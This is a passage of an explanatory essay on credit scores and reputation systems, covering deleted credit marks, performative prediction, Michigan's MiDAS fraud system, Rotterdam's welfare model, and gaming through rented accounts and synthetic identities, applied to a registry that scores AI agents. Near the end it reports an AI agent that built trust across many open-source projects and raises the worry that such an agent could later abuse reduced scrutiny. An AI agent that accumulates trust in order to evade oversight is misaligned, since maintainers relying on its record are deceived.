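Employers were probably responsible for most of this. Banks could see how many payments someone had missed, but employers could see only whether they had missed any, so someone with one unpaid phone bill looked the same to them as someone with a dozen defaults. After the deletion, borrowing rose only among people who had missed many payments, while employment rose about equally whether people had missed many or few.

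Bad marks reduced employment in Sweden but not in the United States. Dobbie and colleagues point out that falling behind on debt is much rarer in Sweden. Only 0.6 percent of Swedish households were late on a mortgage, while about 21 percent of American households were late on some debt, so a Swedish employer had more reason to be alarmed by a bad mark. The Swedish marks were also only three or four years old, while the American bankruptcies were at least seven years old. And the pawnshop borrowers studied in Sweden have few other ways to impress an employer. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and two countries are too few to tell which matters most.

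### The cost to people who never defaulted

Deleting a bad mark can also hurt people who never had one. Suppose 800 borrowers have clean files and 200 have past defaults, and that 5 percent of those with clean files and 25 percent of those with past defaults would default on a new loan. If the lender can no longer tell the two groups apart, it expects 9 percent of all the borrowers to default. Borrowers with past defaults now look much safer, while those with clean files look almost twice as risky as they are.

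Chile did this nationally in February 2012. A new law made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of the country's adults. It covered anyone with less than about $5,000 in unpaid debts. According to press reports, it was meant to help people whom the 2010 earthquake had pushed into debt. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans, but not on store cards or utility bills.

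In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) trained one model with the deleted records and another without them, to estimate how much riskier or safer each borrower looked after the deletion. Borrowing rose by about 12 percent among people who looked safer and fell by 6.4 percent among those who looked riskier. The second group was larger, and total borrowing across the two groups fell by 3.5 percent. The median interest rate on small loans rose from 26 percent to almost 35 percent within a year, while rates on large loans did not change.

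The people who lost out were mostly poorer borrowers with small loans and no defaults, so they closely resembled the people the law was meant to help. Seth Zimmerman, one of the researchers, said in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that this is common when policies restrict information. The relief was also temporary, because three years later almost as many Chileans had a default on file as before the law.

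Other deletions have done less harm. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, a study of US bankruptcy deletions, estimates large gains for the former bankrupts and only a modest loss overall. One likely reason is that American bankruptcies expire a few at a time, so lenders never lose information about a fifth of the population at once. In July 2017, however, US bureaus removed all public records other than bankruptcies together. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* (Fulford and Nagypál, 2020) found that card limits rose by 6 percent for people whose records were removed, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from groups in which the records had been common.

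In these studies, marks affected who could borrow, and in Sweden who could work, much more than who would default. Bankruptcies kept predicting missed payments after lenders could no longer see the bankruptcies, so lenders' reactions cannot have caused all of those missed payments. In Chile, defaults moved in the opposite direction to borrowing, which hints at a self-fulfilling effect, but the change was small enough to be chance. Sweden suggests a less direct loop. A person who loses $1,000 in wages because of an old default has less money to pay her next bill, and a study of lending alone would miss this.

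### Too little history to score

A person with a thin file has a different problem, because she needs a loan to build the record that lenders require. In 2015 the CFPB estimated that 25.9 million American adults, or 11 percent, had no credit record in 2010. In *Technical correction and update to the CFPB’s credit invisibles estimate*, Kambara and Luce (2025) corrected this widely cited figure to 13.5 million, or 5.8 percent. The original data had left out people whose files contained only closed accounts, debts in collection or student loans that were not yet due.

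The correction makes less difference to borrowers than it seems to. Most of the people it moved out of the "no record" group had records too thin or too old to score, and a lender that relies on scores may refuse them too. The correction lowered the estimated share of adults without a score in 2010 only from 19.3 to 18.4 percent. By 2020, 12.5 percent of adults had no score, including 7 million people with no record.

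Even people who have a score may have an unreliable one. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to data on their homes, mortgages and backgrounds to test how well a common score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among mortgage applicants. For applicants whom lenders had rejected, they used repayment of other loans, such as car loans. The score predicted default 7 to 9 percent less well for minority and low-income applicants than for others.

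A noisy score hurts applicants who are better than average, because a sensible lender gives it less weight and relies more on the average. Suppose 85 percent of applicants repay, the lender requires a 90 percent chance of repayment, and one applicant's score suggests 95 percent. If the lender gives the score a weight of 0.8 and the average a weight of 0.2, it estimates her chance at 93 percent and approves her. If the same score is noisier and gets a weight of only 0.4, the estimate is 89 percent and the lender refuses her.

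Blattner and Nelson tried training a separate model for each group and using more advanced methods, but the gap in precision hardly narrowed. About half of it came from what was in the files, such as having few loans or few years of history. They estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gaps in mortgage approval by roughly half. They also describe a feedback loop they call "credit score hysteresis", in which people who cannot borrow now have less informative files later, which makes it harder for them to borrow then.

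Having a credit record can help even borrowers who look risky. Beck, Behr and de Freitas Oliveira report in *Information Sharing, Access to Finance, Loan Contract Design, and the Labor Market* that when Brazil's public credit registry expanded to cover more firms, the risky firms it added borrowed more, mainly from banks they had not used before. Banks are apparently more willing to lend to a new client with a mediocre record than to one they know nothing about.

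### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. In this theory, the model a company uses changes the data on which the company trains its next model. Ordinary statistics assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the company uses.

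Suppose a lender charges a group of borrowers more when it expects more of them to default, and the extra cost causes some defaults:

actual default rate = 6% + 0.4 × predicted default rate

The lender first predicts that 6 percent of borrowers will default, and 8.4 percent do. It retrains the model and predicts 8.4 percent, but about 9.4 percent default. The predictions keep rising by smaller steps toward 10 percent, where prediction and outcome agree.

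Perdomo and colleagues call such a model stable. It is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The model is accurate, but four of the ten percentage points exist only because the lender priced these borrowers as risky. An auditor who compared the predictions with later defaults would find nothing wrong. She could detect the loop only by seeing what happens when the lender changes its prices or when a mark disappears from the file.

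Retraining does not always reach a stable model. If the 0.4 in the formula were 1 or more, the predictions would climb until the lender expected everyone to default. Predictions can also cause the opposite of what they predict. A shop that predicts little abuse may open its gate and attract abusers, then predict a lot of abuse, close the gate and see them leave. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of this kind in which retraining flips between 0 and 1 forever and no stable model exists. They prove that retraining does settle if a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the data and the company's measure of error meets certain conditions.

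A stable model can still be a bad one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a company can always find predictions that match the outcomes they help to produce, but that these may be the least informative predictions possible. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every prediction came true. A lender that gave every borrower a 50 percent chance of default would see half of them default without being able to tell in advance which ones, whereas if it had predicted no defaults, there would have been none.

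A lender's interest rates can also change who applies. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a market in which high rates drive away safer borrowers, who are more sensitive to cost. The lender then trains its next model on a riskier group, even if the rates caused nobody to default.

### A new agent that cannot make its first purchase

The loop can be complete for an agent. Suppose a registry scores agents by this formula:

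score = (2 + successes) / (4 + transactions)

A new agent's score starts at 0.5, as if the agent had already had two successes and two failures. One success raises it to 0.6, two to 0.67 and three to 0.71. If a shop admits agents that score at least 0.7, three successful purchases are enough. But if every shop uses the same threshold, a new agent can never make its first purchase.

Perhaps 95 of every 100 new agents would behave perfectly, but the registry's records cannot show this, because all 100 stay at 0.5 and no newcomer is ever recorded as wrongly doubted. Retraining the model would not help, since there is no new data to train it on.

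Hood's draft standard starts new agents between 0.40 and 0.60, so it would lead to the same deadlock if every shop required a score of at least 0.7. He lets each site set its own minimum, and mentions that a site could send low-scoring agents to human review or give them less authority, which would let some in. His draft also favors older agents with clean histories. If an issuer counted idle time, honest and dishonest newcomers alike could wait until their scores were high enough.

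One shop that accepted lower scores could end the deadlock for everyone, but it would bear the losses from dishonest newcomers while its competitors could wait and admit only those that had proved themselves. The registry could instead start every agent above 0.7, but then an agent with a bad record could come back under a new name.

### Letting newcomers in

A shop can limit what a new agent may spend. Suppose that 90 of 100 newcomers are honest and 10 pay with stolen cards, and that the shop caps each newcomer's first three purchases at $20. Each thief gets away with $20, and its score falls to 0.4. The shop loses $200 in total, or about $2.20 for each of the 90 honest agents that gain a record. The cap also inconveniences the honest agents' customers, who cannot yet use these agents to buy a $300 headset.

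A patient thief could make three honest purchases and then order something expensive, so the cap should rise in steps. Both the cap and any limit on disputes should apply to each verified operator, not to each agent.

An operator could bear the risk itself by putting up a deposit, say $200, which it loses if the agent misbehaves. Banks do something similar when they offer people with thin files credit cards secured by a deposit. A large company would hardly notice the $200, but a student who has written an agent might, especially if 500 shops each required a separate deposit. A registry could hold one deposit that covers all of them. The registry should also decide when an operator forfeits the deposit, because a shop that kept the money would have a reason to find fault.

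An established operator could instead sponsor a newcomer and have its own score lowered if the newcomer misbehaves. This needs no cash, and the sponsor has a reason to check the newcomer carefully. But established operators would then decide who may compete with them, and they could charge for sponsorship or refuse it. Independent developers would be most likely to go without a sponsor.

Random admission requires neither money nor connections. If each shop admits one in fifty of the newcomers that apply, an agent that applies to 150 shops will on average get the three purchases it needs. Each shop would have to draw only once per agent, since a program can easily apply fifty times. Shops would lose money to some thieves, and an unlucky honest agent could wait a long time. In return, the registry would get the records it needs to check whether 0.5 is a fair starting score, just as a bank can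 check its fraud flags by letting a few flagged payments through.

A small spending cap for each verified operator looks like the best choice for most newcomers, because it costs little and excludes few honest agents. Admitting a few agents at random under the same cap would also be worthwhile for the data it would provide.

### When old marks should expire

Expiry helps agents with a bad record, but it does not solve the newcomer's problem. An agent with two successes and one failure scores 0.57. When the failure expires, the agent's score rises only to 0.67, which is still below the gate. If the whole record expired, the score would return to 0.5, and the agent would still need one of the other remedies to get in.

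How long a bad mark stays on a credit record varies widely by country. Dobbie and colleagues report that most marks last three years in Sweden, six in Britain and Canada, and fifteen in Brazil. An agent's marks should probably expire much sooner, because an operator can fix a fault in an afternoon, and a mark from before the repair may mean nothing afterward. But if marks expire too soon, a shop has to learn about the same bad agent repeatedly.

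A registry could choose how long marks last by repeating the hidden-bankruptcy test. It would store expired marks privately and leave them out of its scores. It would then check whether agents with a hidden mark misbehave more often than others with the same score. If they do, the marks are expiring too early. The registry should also let marks expire one by one, as American bankruptcies do. If it deleted them all at once, shops might set stricter requirements for every agent, as Chilean lenders raised their rates on small loans.

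### One mistake at every shop

A shared score lets a new, honest agent qualify at 100 shops with three trial purchases in total, instead of three at each shop, or 300 in all. But it also spreads mistakes. If one shop wrongly reports a failure for an agent with three successes, the agent's score drops from 0.71 to 0.63 and all 100 shops refuse it, whereas with separate scores only that one shop would.

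The same mistake leaves an agent with 300 successes with a score of still about 0.99. Errors therefore lower scores the most for agents with short histories, whose scores are already the least reliable.

An error can look more credible when several companies repeat it. If two monitoring companies both pass on the shop's report and the registry counts it twice, the agent's score falls to 0.56. Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues (2026) warn against this problem in merchant checks in *Distance from the Truth*, a white paper from the verification company ChainIT. They propose recording the source of each piece of evidence, so that two companies repeating one error do not count as two independent confirmations. An agent registry could do the same and count each incident once.

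A bad mark can also influence decisions where it is irrelevant, as old bankruptcies would if employers relied on them. A report that an agent loaded too many pages may be a good reason to slow the agent down, but a registry should test whether such reports predict payment fraud before shops use them to refuse purchases.

With the formula and gate used here, an agent with three successes and one false failure needs two more successes to be admitted again. It cannot earn them while every shop refuses it, so someone has to find the mistake and correct the record.

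## Automated fraud findings in Michigan and Rotterdam

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency relied on a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud by people claiming benefits, decide cases and start collecting the debts. The agency eventually reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, but it had already taken money from many of the people it had accused. In the Dutch city of Rotterdam, a risk score only selected which welfare recipients officials would investigate, but a high score could bring an investigator to someone's home.

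Michigan ordered its automated system after a deep recession. By 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and state auditors found that it had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

### From a mismatch to a debt

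MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports, and a discrepancy could start a case. Northern Express describes a claimant whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and the system treated the difference as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name, and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

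In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounts former claimants' allegation that the system averaged their income over a whole quarter, which could also create a discrepancy. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then loses her job. The average is $500 a week, so her truthful reports of no income in the other eight weeks look false.

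After flagging a case, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. The same court's later ruling, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, describes what followed. Claimants had 10 days to answer on the agency's website or 14 days by mail. If they missed the deadline, the system recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even when a claimant indicated that she had not meant to give false information, and MiDAS had no way to distinguish lies from mistakes.

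Many claimants never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so the agency often wrote to old addresses, or to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013, and the questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014. She admitted she had been deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud, and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

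A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommended decisions and to tell claimants what information counted against them. The agency did neither, and its new form did not warn people that not responding would count as fraud. But CSG had also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud.

Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that the agency could seize their tax refunds and then part of their wages. A timely appeal did not always prevent seizure. The Michigan Supreme Court, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), recounts that Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for $19,910. The state's hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. In September the agency declared its finding "null and void", and later returned the money.

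Someone who alleges fraud normally has to prove it, but here the agency needed only a mismatch between two numbers and a missed deadline. The claimant then had to show that she had been honest, sometimes about a week several years earlier. The agency also had a financial reason to keep the rule. According to the plaintiffs, its contingency fund grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016.

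### Who checked the findings

The agency later worked with the US Department of Labor to re-examine 22,427 of the cases that the computer had decided alone. It concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

Some of the 93 percent of claimants may still have received the wrong amount. Kristen Mendyk conceded that she had reported her wages incorrectly, but said it was a mistake. If it was, she owed the state $9,355 in overpaid benefits, but not the $22,702 in penalties it had added. She later signed a settlement admitting fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70.

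Fraud findings were often reversed even when employees had been involved. By May 2017, the agency had also reviewed about half of 28,000 cases in which employees had played some part, and had reversed about 44 percent of those it reviewed (Associated Press, 2017). Employees may have handled clearer cases, so their involvement may not explain why this rate was lower than 93 percent. They also followed the same rules as the software, under which a missing answer meant fraud. In Mendyk's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the decision, but the system's log labeled changes that took a few seconds late in the evening as "batch", its term for an automatic step.

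The final review covered 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The agency reversed about 44,000 of them, and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, WKAR (2017) reported. A better appeals process would have done little for people who never appealed, so someone had to review the files without waiting for complaints.

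### Nine years of repair

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped using a computer to decide fraud cases in August 2015. In February 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to make its reforms binding, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

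Compensation took much longer. Bauserman sued in September 2015, but the Michigan Supreme Court did not decide until July 2022, by four votes to three, that claimants could seek damages from the state. A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). It covered about 3,200 people (Bridge Michigan, 2024) out of the roughly 40,000 whom the agency had wrongly accused. The others did not qualify because the settlement was for people who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023).

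Claimants had less success in the other lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* In 2023 a federal appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. The four plaintiffs still in the case had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before they lost any money, and no earlier ruling had clearly established that this process was inadequate. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

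One woman told Bridge Michigan that the state was still taking her money even after clearing her of fraud. In his work on challenging automated decisions, Stewart calls this "standards without remedies": a person wins, but nobody corrects the record. She can still lose her tax refund after overcoming the four earlier obstacles he identifies: no reason for the decision, no evidence, nowhere to appeal, and no clear standard for the appeal.

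### How old investigations shaped Rotterdam's score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and investigated on average about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some had to send in bank statements, while others had home visits where investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how journalists spent almost two years obtaining the model. They asked dozens of cities for similar material, and only Rotterdam gave them this much.

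The model used 315 inputs, including age, language skills, relationships and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It ran each person's data through 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman. Each tree corrected the errors of those before it, and the model combined their results into a score between 0 and 1.

Rotterdam's model was trained on people the city had already investigated. About half of them were labeled as having some irregularity, compared with 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. The city had selected the people outside that sample through anonymous tips, through sweeps of particular groups, such as young men in one neighborhood, and later through the model itself.

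Suppose 21 percent of both men and women have an irregularity. The city investigates 100 women after tips and finds 50 irregularities, then investigates 100 men in a sweep and finds 20. A model trained on these results would rate women as more than twice as risky, although the difference came from how the city chose its cases. Retraining could correct part of the error, because investigators would find fewer irregularities among the women the model picked. But the city would rarely investigate people with low scores, so it would learn about them mainly from its random sample.

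Braun and colleagues changed selected facts in everyone's records and counted how many people the model flagged. It flagged about 2.2 times as many when everyone spoke poor Dutch as when everyone spoke good Dutch, and 1.25 times as many when everyone was a woman as when everyone was a man. It flagged more than five times as many when everyone was a migrant mother as when everyone was a single Dutch man. Age was the most important input, and being young raised the score. Yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880.

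These tests show that the model treated groups differently, but not whether the groups it scored as riskier actually had more irregularities. Braun and colleagues could not check this because the city withheld the results of the investigations. They learned that the model was 50 percent better than random selection. If that means investigators found irregularities in about 32 of every 100 people it flagged, compared with 21 of every 100 selected at random, the model was of some use, but the other 68 were investigated for nothing. One expert called it "essentially random guessing", which seems a little harsh.

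Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after finding bias it could not remove. According to the Pulitzer Center's account of the same investigation, outside auditors had also found that recipients could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fairer model

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications on 15 inputs and left out gender, age and nationality. The city consulted experts and welfare recipients, and gave journalists access to the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city still had to train the model on past investigations.

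The first version wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western nationality. Whether a model looks biased can depend on the measure, though. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the first version flagged 44 percent of the non-Dutch and 26 percent of the Dutch. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 33 percent of the non-Dutch and 40 percent of the Dutch. When applicants in two groups really do make errors at different rates, a model generally cannot be equal on every such measure. The city chose to equalize the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged.

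It did this by changing the weight of some cases in the training data, and most of the gap disappeared in tests. In the summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff could have corrected the excess flags, but found the reversed bias harder to explain. With so few applications, chance may have played a part.

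The project's manager wanted another year of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, ended the project in November 2023 because he could not have justified a biased algorithm, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Amsterdam had spent about €500,000. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis.

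### An agent whose operator does not answer

Fixing one of Michigan's failures would have left the others in place. Claimants would still have had to prove their honesty even if every letter had arrived. An examiner who read every file but followed the same rules would still have treated a failure to reply as fraud.

An agent registry could repeat all of these failures. Suppose a programmer runs a small price-comparison agent by herself. Her log shows one request for a page, but the shop's log shows forty because it counts every picture on the page. The registry's software notices the mismatch on Friday evening and emails her a question. She is away for the weekend and doesn't reply, so on Sunday the registry records "confirmed abuse", and every shop that uses its scores blocks her agent.

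The evidence is as weak as in Michigan, but the two logs make it easier to check. The registry also doesn't need to judge intentions. Forty real page requests in a second could burden a small shop whether or not the programmer meant harm, so the registry can record what the agent did without using words like "abuse".

The registry can infer almost nothing from her silence. It could reasonably keep a temporary limit on the agent until she replies, but it should not treat the missing reply as proof. She should have to explain the forty requests only after the shop shows that they took place and came from her agent.

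A human reviewer helps only if she can reach a different conclusion from the software. An employee who sees only a score of 30 and a rule that blocks everything below 50 can only agree. The registry could test its reviewers by giving them blocks it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch. Reviewers should also examine random samples of undisputed blocks and of agents with good scores. Otherwise the registry will train its next model on a sample as skewed as Rotterdam's.

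The registry can correct errors much faster than Michigan did. Abiri argues that a successful challenge should fix the rule as well as the individual outcome. Once the programmer has shown that the shop counts pictures as pages, the registry can recalculate every score that used the shop's log, including those of operators who never complained. It also has to send the corrections to every shop that stored an old score. Otherwise, the programmer could win her dispute and still find her agent blocked.

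### When the harm reaches a person

Carr reports that Michigan claimants lost their homes and went bankrupt. An agent has no rent to pay, and its operator can restart it after a block, losing at most some time. A registry can therefore tolerate more false positives than a welfare office can, as long as the damage is limited to the software.

Blocking an agent may also harm the people who sell or use it. The programmer loses income if shops block her only product. A customer may lose more, depending on whether her errand has a deadline, whether she can do it herself and how many sites refuse her agent at once. For example, a customer whose disability makes websites hard to use might have her agent check her account with the unemployment agency for letters. If the agency's website blocked the agent, a questionnaire could arrive and ten days could pass without her seeing it. She would then be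 in the same position as Cahoo, even though she had arranged for her letters to be read.

A website can't easily tell which customers depend on their agents, and it should not have to ask about their disabilities. Sites that handle benefits, medicine or bank accounts should therefore offer everyone another way to reach them, such as a telephone line, and excuse a deadline that someone missed because their agent was blocked.

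### Blocking first and reviewing later

During an attack, a gate should block agents without waiting for a human reviewer. Suppose 1,000 agents begin testing stolen card numbers at a shop, each trying ten a minute. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to respond, the attackers can make 150,000 attempts, while an automatic rule could stop them within seconds. If the rule also blocks 50 honest agents that run on the same software, their customers wait 15 minutes for the reviewer.

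Failing to flag a claim can be expensive too. An audit found that after March 2020 the same Michigan agency overpaid more than $6 billion on claims it should have flagged for review, according to Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023).

In US law, a state must hold a hearing before it cuts off someone's welfare payments. In other cases, courts weigh the person's interest and the risk of a mistake against the government's reasons for acting quickly. These rules don't bind a private shop, but the same weighing shows why blocking first suits the card attack, where delay causes the damage, and did not suit MiDAS. Michigan was mostly pursuing money it had already paid out, often years earlier. Waiting a month for an examiner would have done the state little harm, while a wrong demand could cost a claimant her wages.

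An emergency block should be narrow and short. The shop could refuse the agents' card payments but let them browse, and lift the block after an hour unless an employee renews it. An attacker could wait out the hour and start again, but the rule would stop the new attack within seconds, and the second block could last longer. The registry should not change the agents' lasting scores until someone has reviewed the evidence, because a lower score would hurt an honest agent at every other shop.

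Companies will be tempted to call every block an emergency, and a busy company may never review the evidence. In Michigan, a missed deadline counted against the claimant, but if a company doesn't review the evidence for an emergency block in time, the agent should regain access.

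## Gaming: rented credit histories, synthetic identities and fake agent reviews

Many of the people Michigan and Rotterdam investigated had done nothing wrong. Scoring systems also make the opposite mistake of rating people as more reliable than they are, and some people will pay for a higher score than they deserve. Around 2007, Americans with poor credit could pay a company to add them to a stranger's old, well-kept credit card account. They never received the card, but the account's whole history appeared in their credit files.

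### Renting a stranger's credit history

A cardholder can add an authorized user, such as her husband or daughter, who can use the account but isn't liable for the debt. The card issuer reports the account's full history to the credit bureaus under both names, so an eighteen-year-old can quickly gain a ten-year-old account on her credit record. FICO scores used to give such an account the same weight as one the authorized user had opened.

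Brokers charged people a fee to be added to the credit card accounts of strangers with good histories. They paid the cardholders part of the fee and kept the rest. The FTC later accused one broker, BoostMyScore, of charging between $325 and $4,000 and promising that scores would rise by 100 to 120 points within two to six weeks.

On June 5, 2007, Fair Isaac (now FICO) announced that its next model, FICO 08, would ignore authorized-user accounts. The company's research indicated that the new model would predict better than the old one even without those accounts.

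A fair-lending rule made it hard for lenders to disregard rented accounts. In the 1970s, women complained that they could not get credit because lenders reported accounts they shared with their husbands under the husband's name alone. Since 1975, Regulation B has required lenders to report an account for both spouses when one of them is an authorized user, and to consider that history when either applies for credit. But credit files generally don't show which authorized users are spouses (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010, *Credit Where None is Due?*). Lenders may therefore have to count the account history of every authorized user, including those who paid a stranger to be added.

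Several banks told FICO that they relied on its score to comply with this rule and would not use a version that left these accounts out, according to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*. But the head of VantageScore, a competitor that the three large bureaus own, said lenders complied just as well using his company's score, which had never counted authorized users.

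FICO reversed its decision in 2008. In *Fair Isaac Innovation Will Restore Authorized User Accounts*, the company announced a technique that would reduce the effect of tampering while letting genuine authorized users benefit, but it did not explain how the technique worked. Tom Quinn, a FICO vice president, said in American Banker that the change would also limit the benefit for as many as 50 million legitimate users, because nobody could tell a relative from a stranger whom a broker had introduced.

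### How much a rented account was worth

Avery and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve, estimated what a customer could gain. They took 232,467 people's credit records and added an imaginary card account to each record. The account was opened in March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments. They recalculated everyone's score with the imitation model that Federal Reserve staff had built for its 2007 report. That model ranks people from 0 to 100, so someone with a score of 25 ranks above about a quarter of the population.

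The average score rose by 6.9 points, but people with short credit histories or few accounts gained much more. The average for those with no more than two accounts of their own rose from 44.6 to 64.0, and those whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points. A rented account helped much less when the borrower had a record of late payments. Among borrowers with subprime scores, the range in which loans are most expensive, about half of those with thin files moved into a better category, but only about 8 percent of those with two or more recent late payments did.

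These figures are upper limits, because Avery and colleagues chose an unusually good account. FICO's simulations, which one of its scientists presented in an FTC case against RCA Credit Services, found that adding such accounts rarely lifted a low score into the 700s quickly (Duque-Ribeiro, in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization*). RCA had promised its customers such increases, and it lost the case. So the brokers were often deceiving their customers as well as the lenders. BoostMyScore settled in 2020 and accepted a judgment of $6.6 million, but it could afford to pay only about $65,000. The company had advertised its service as legal, but the FTC said it "has never determined that credit piggybacking is legal" (Orrick, 2020).

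Nobody knows how many people rented accounts, because a rented account looks the same in a credit file as a shared one. Avery and colleagues tested FICO's original plan by rebuilding their model without any authorized-user accounts, and found that it was almost as accurate. A standard measure of how well a score separates good payers from bad ones fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss was generally larger for people with thin or short files.

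When a young woman is an authorized user on her parents' credit account, their payment record is some evidence of her own credit risk, because parents who pay their bills on time may also help her pay hers. A stranger who pays to be added to the same account gets the same entry in his credit file without the family support that made it informative.

### Gaming and improvement

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, 2016) describes this kind of contest as a game in which a company first chooses its scoring rule. Each person who knows the rule then changes their record if being accepted is worth more to them than the money or effort required. The company should therefore choose a rule that will still work after people have responded to it.

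Suppose a lender has a cutoff of 80, a loan is worth $200 to each applicant, and faking one point costs $10. Anyone whose real score is at least 60 can afford to reach 80. The lender could raise the cutoff to 100, which only people with real scores of 80 or more can afford to reach. It would then accept exactly the people it originally wanted, but they would have to fake up to 20 points to get in. An applicant with a real score of 90 who refuses to fake any points would not get a loan.

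The solution also depends on fake points costing everyone the same. If a professional can fake points for $5 each, he can get from 60 to 100 for $200. The higher cutoff would then admit him and exclude the honest applicant with 90.

Instead of raising the cutoff, the lender could try to score only facts that people cannot fake. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, explain why this is difficult. A borrower's score rises by the same amount whether she pays off a debt or moves it to a lender that does not report it, but only paying it off makes her more likely to repay a new loan. Miller and colleagues call paying it off improvement and moving it gaming. To reward only improvement, the lender has to know which facts cause people to repay and which are only correlated with repayment. Miller and colleagues prove that designing such a rule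 is at least as hard as working out those causes.

Records of past borrowers may not help much in predicting how people will game a score. Before brokers started selling authorized-user spots on credit accounts, most authorized users were relatives of the account holder, so the data could not show what would happen once strangers could buy the same entry on their credit reports.

An agent's operator has a similar choice. Suppose a registry lowers the score of any agent that loads more than ten pages a minute. An operator whose agent loads forty can slow it down, which helps the shop, or split the requests evenly among four identities. Each identity would then have a perfect record, although the shop's servers would be as busy as before. The registry could prevent this by applying the limit to the operator's total, but only if it knew that the same operator ran all four identities.

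### Building a good record in order to spend it

Some fraudsters earn good credit scores by repaying their debts. In a "bust-out", a borrower pays on time for months or years while lenders raise her limits, then borrows as much as she can and disappears. Her score before then accurately reflects her payment history, but not her intention to stop paying.

Some people do this under their own names. Others use a synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details, such as a real Social Security number and a made-up name. The number may belong to a child who won't apply for credit for years, so there may be no victim to report the fraud. The lender may then record the unpaid account as an ordinary default, which makes estimates of the total losses unreliable.

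A long credit record protects a lender from invented borrowers only if the amount it will lend grows more slowly than the cost of building the record. Suppose a fraudster spends $300 a year to keep up one invented borrower's good record, and after three years, or $900, lenders will trust that borrower with $20,000. Requiring a fourth year of good history would cost the fraudster only another $300, and if the lender then also raised the limit by $2,000, waiting would make the fraud more profitable.

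Software can maintain far more false identities at once than a person can. In February 2026 the security firm Socket described an AI agent that had proposed code changes to dozens of open-source projects within about two weeks. Some projects accepted its code, and the agent cited this in emails offering its help to maintainers of other projects.

The accepted code seems to have been harmless, and possibly useful. By Miller and colleagues' definition, an agent that contributes good code is improving rather than gaming. But maintainers tend to check a trusted contributor's work less closely, and an agent can earn that trust at many projects at once. Maintainers can't tell from the early contributions whether the operator plans to abuse that trust later.

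### Fake reviews in an open registry

Building a reputation through real work takes time, but a fake review costs a few cents at most on the largest open agent registry that researchers have studied.

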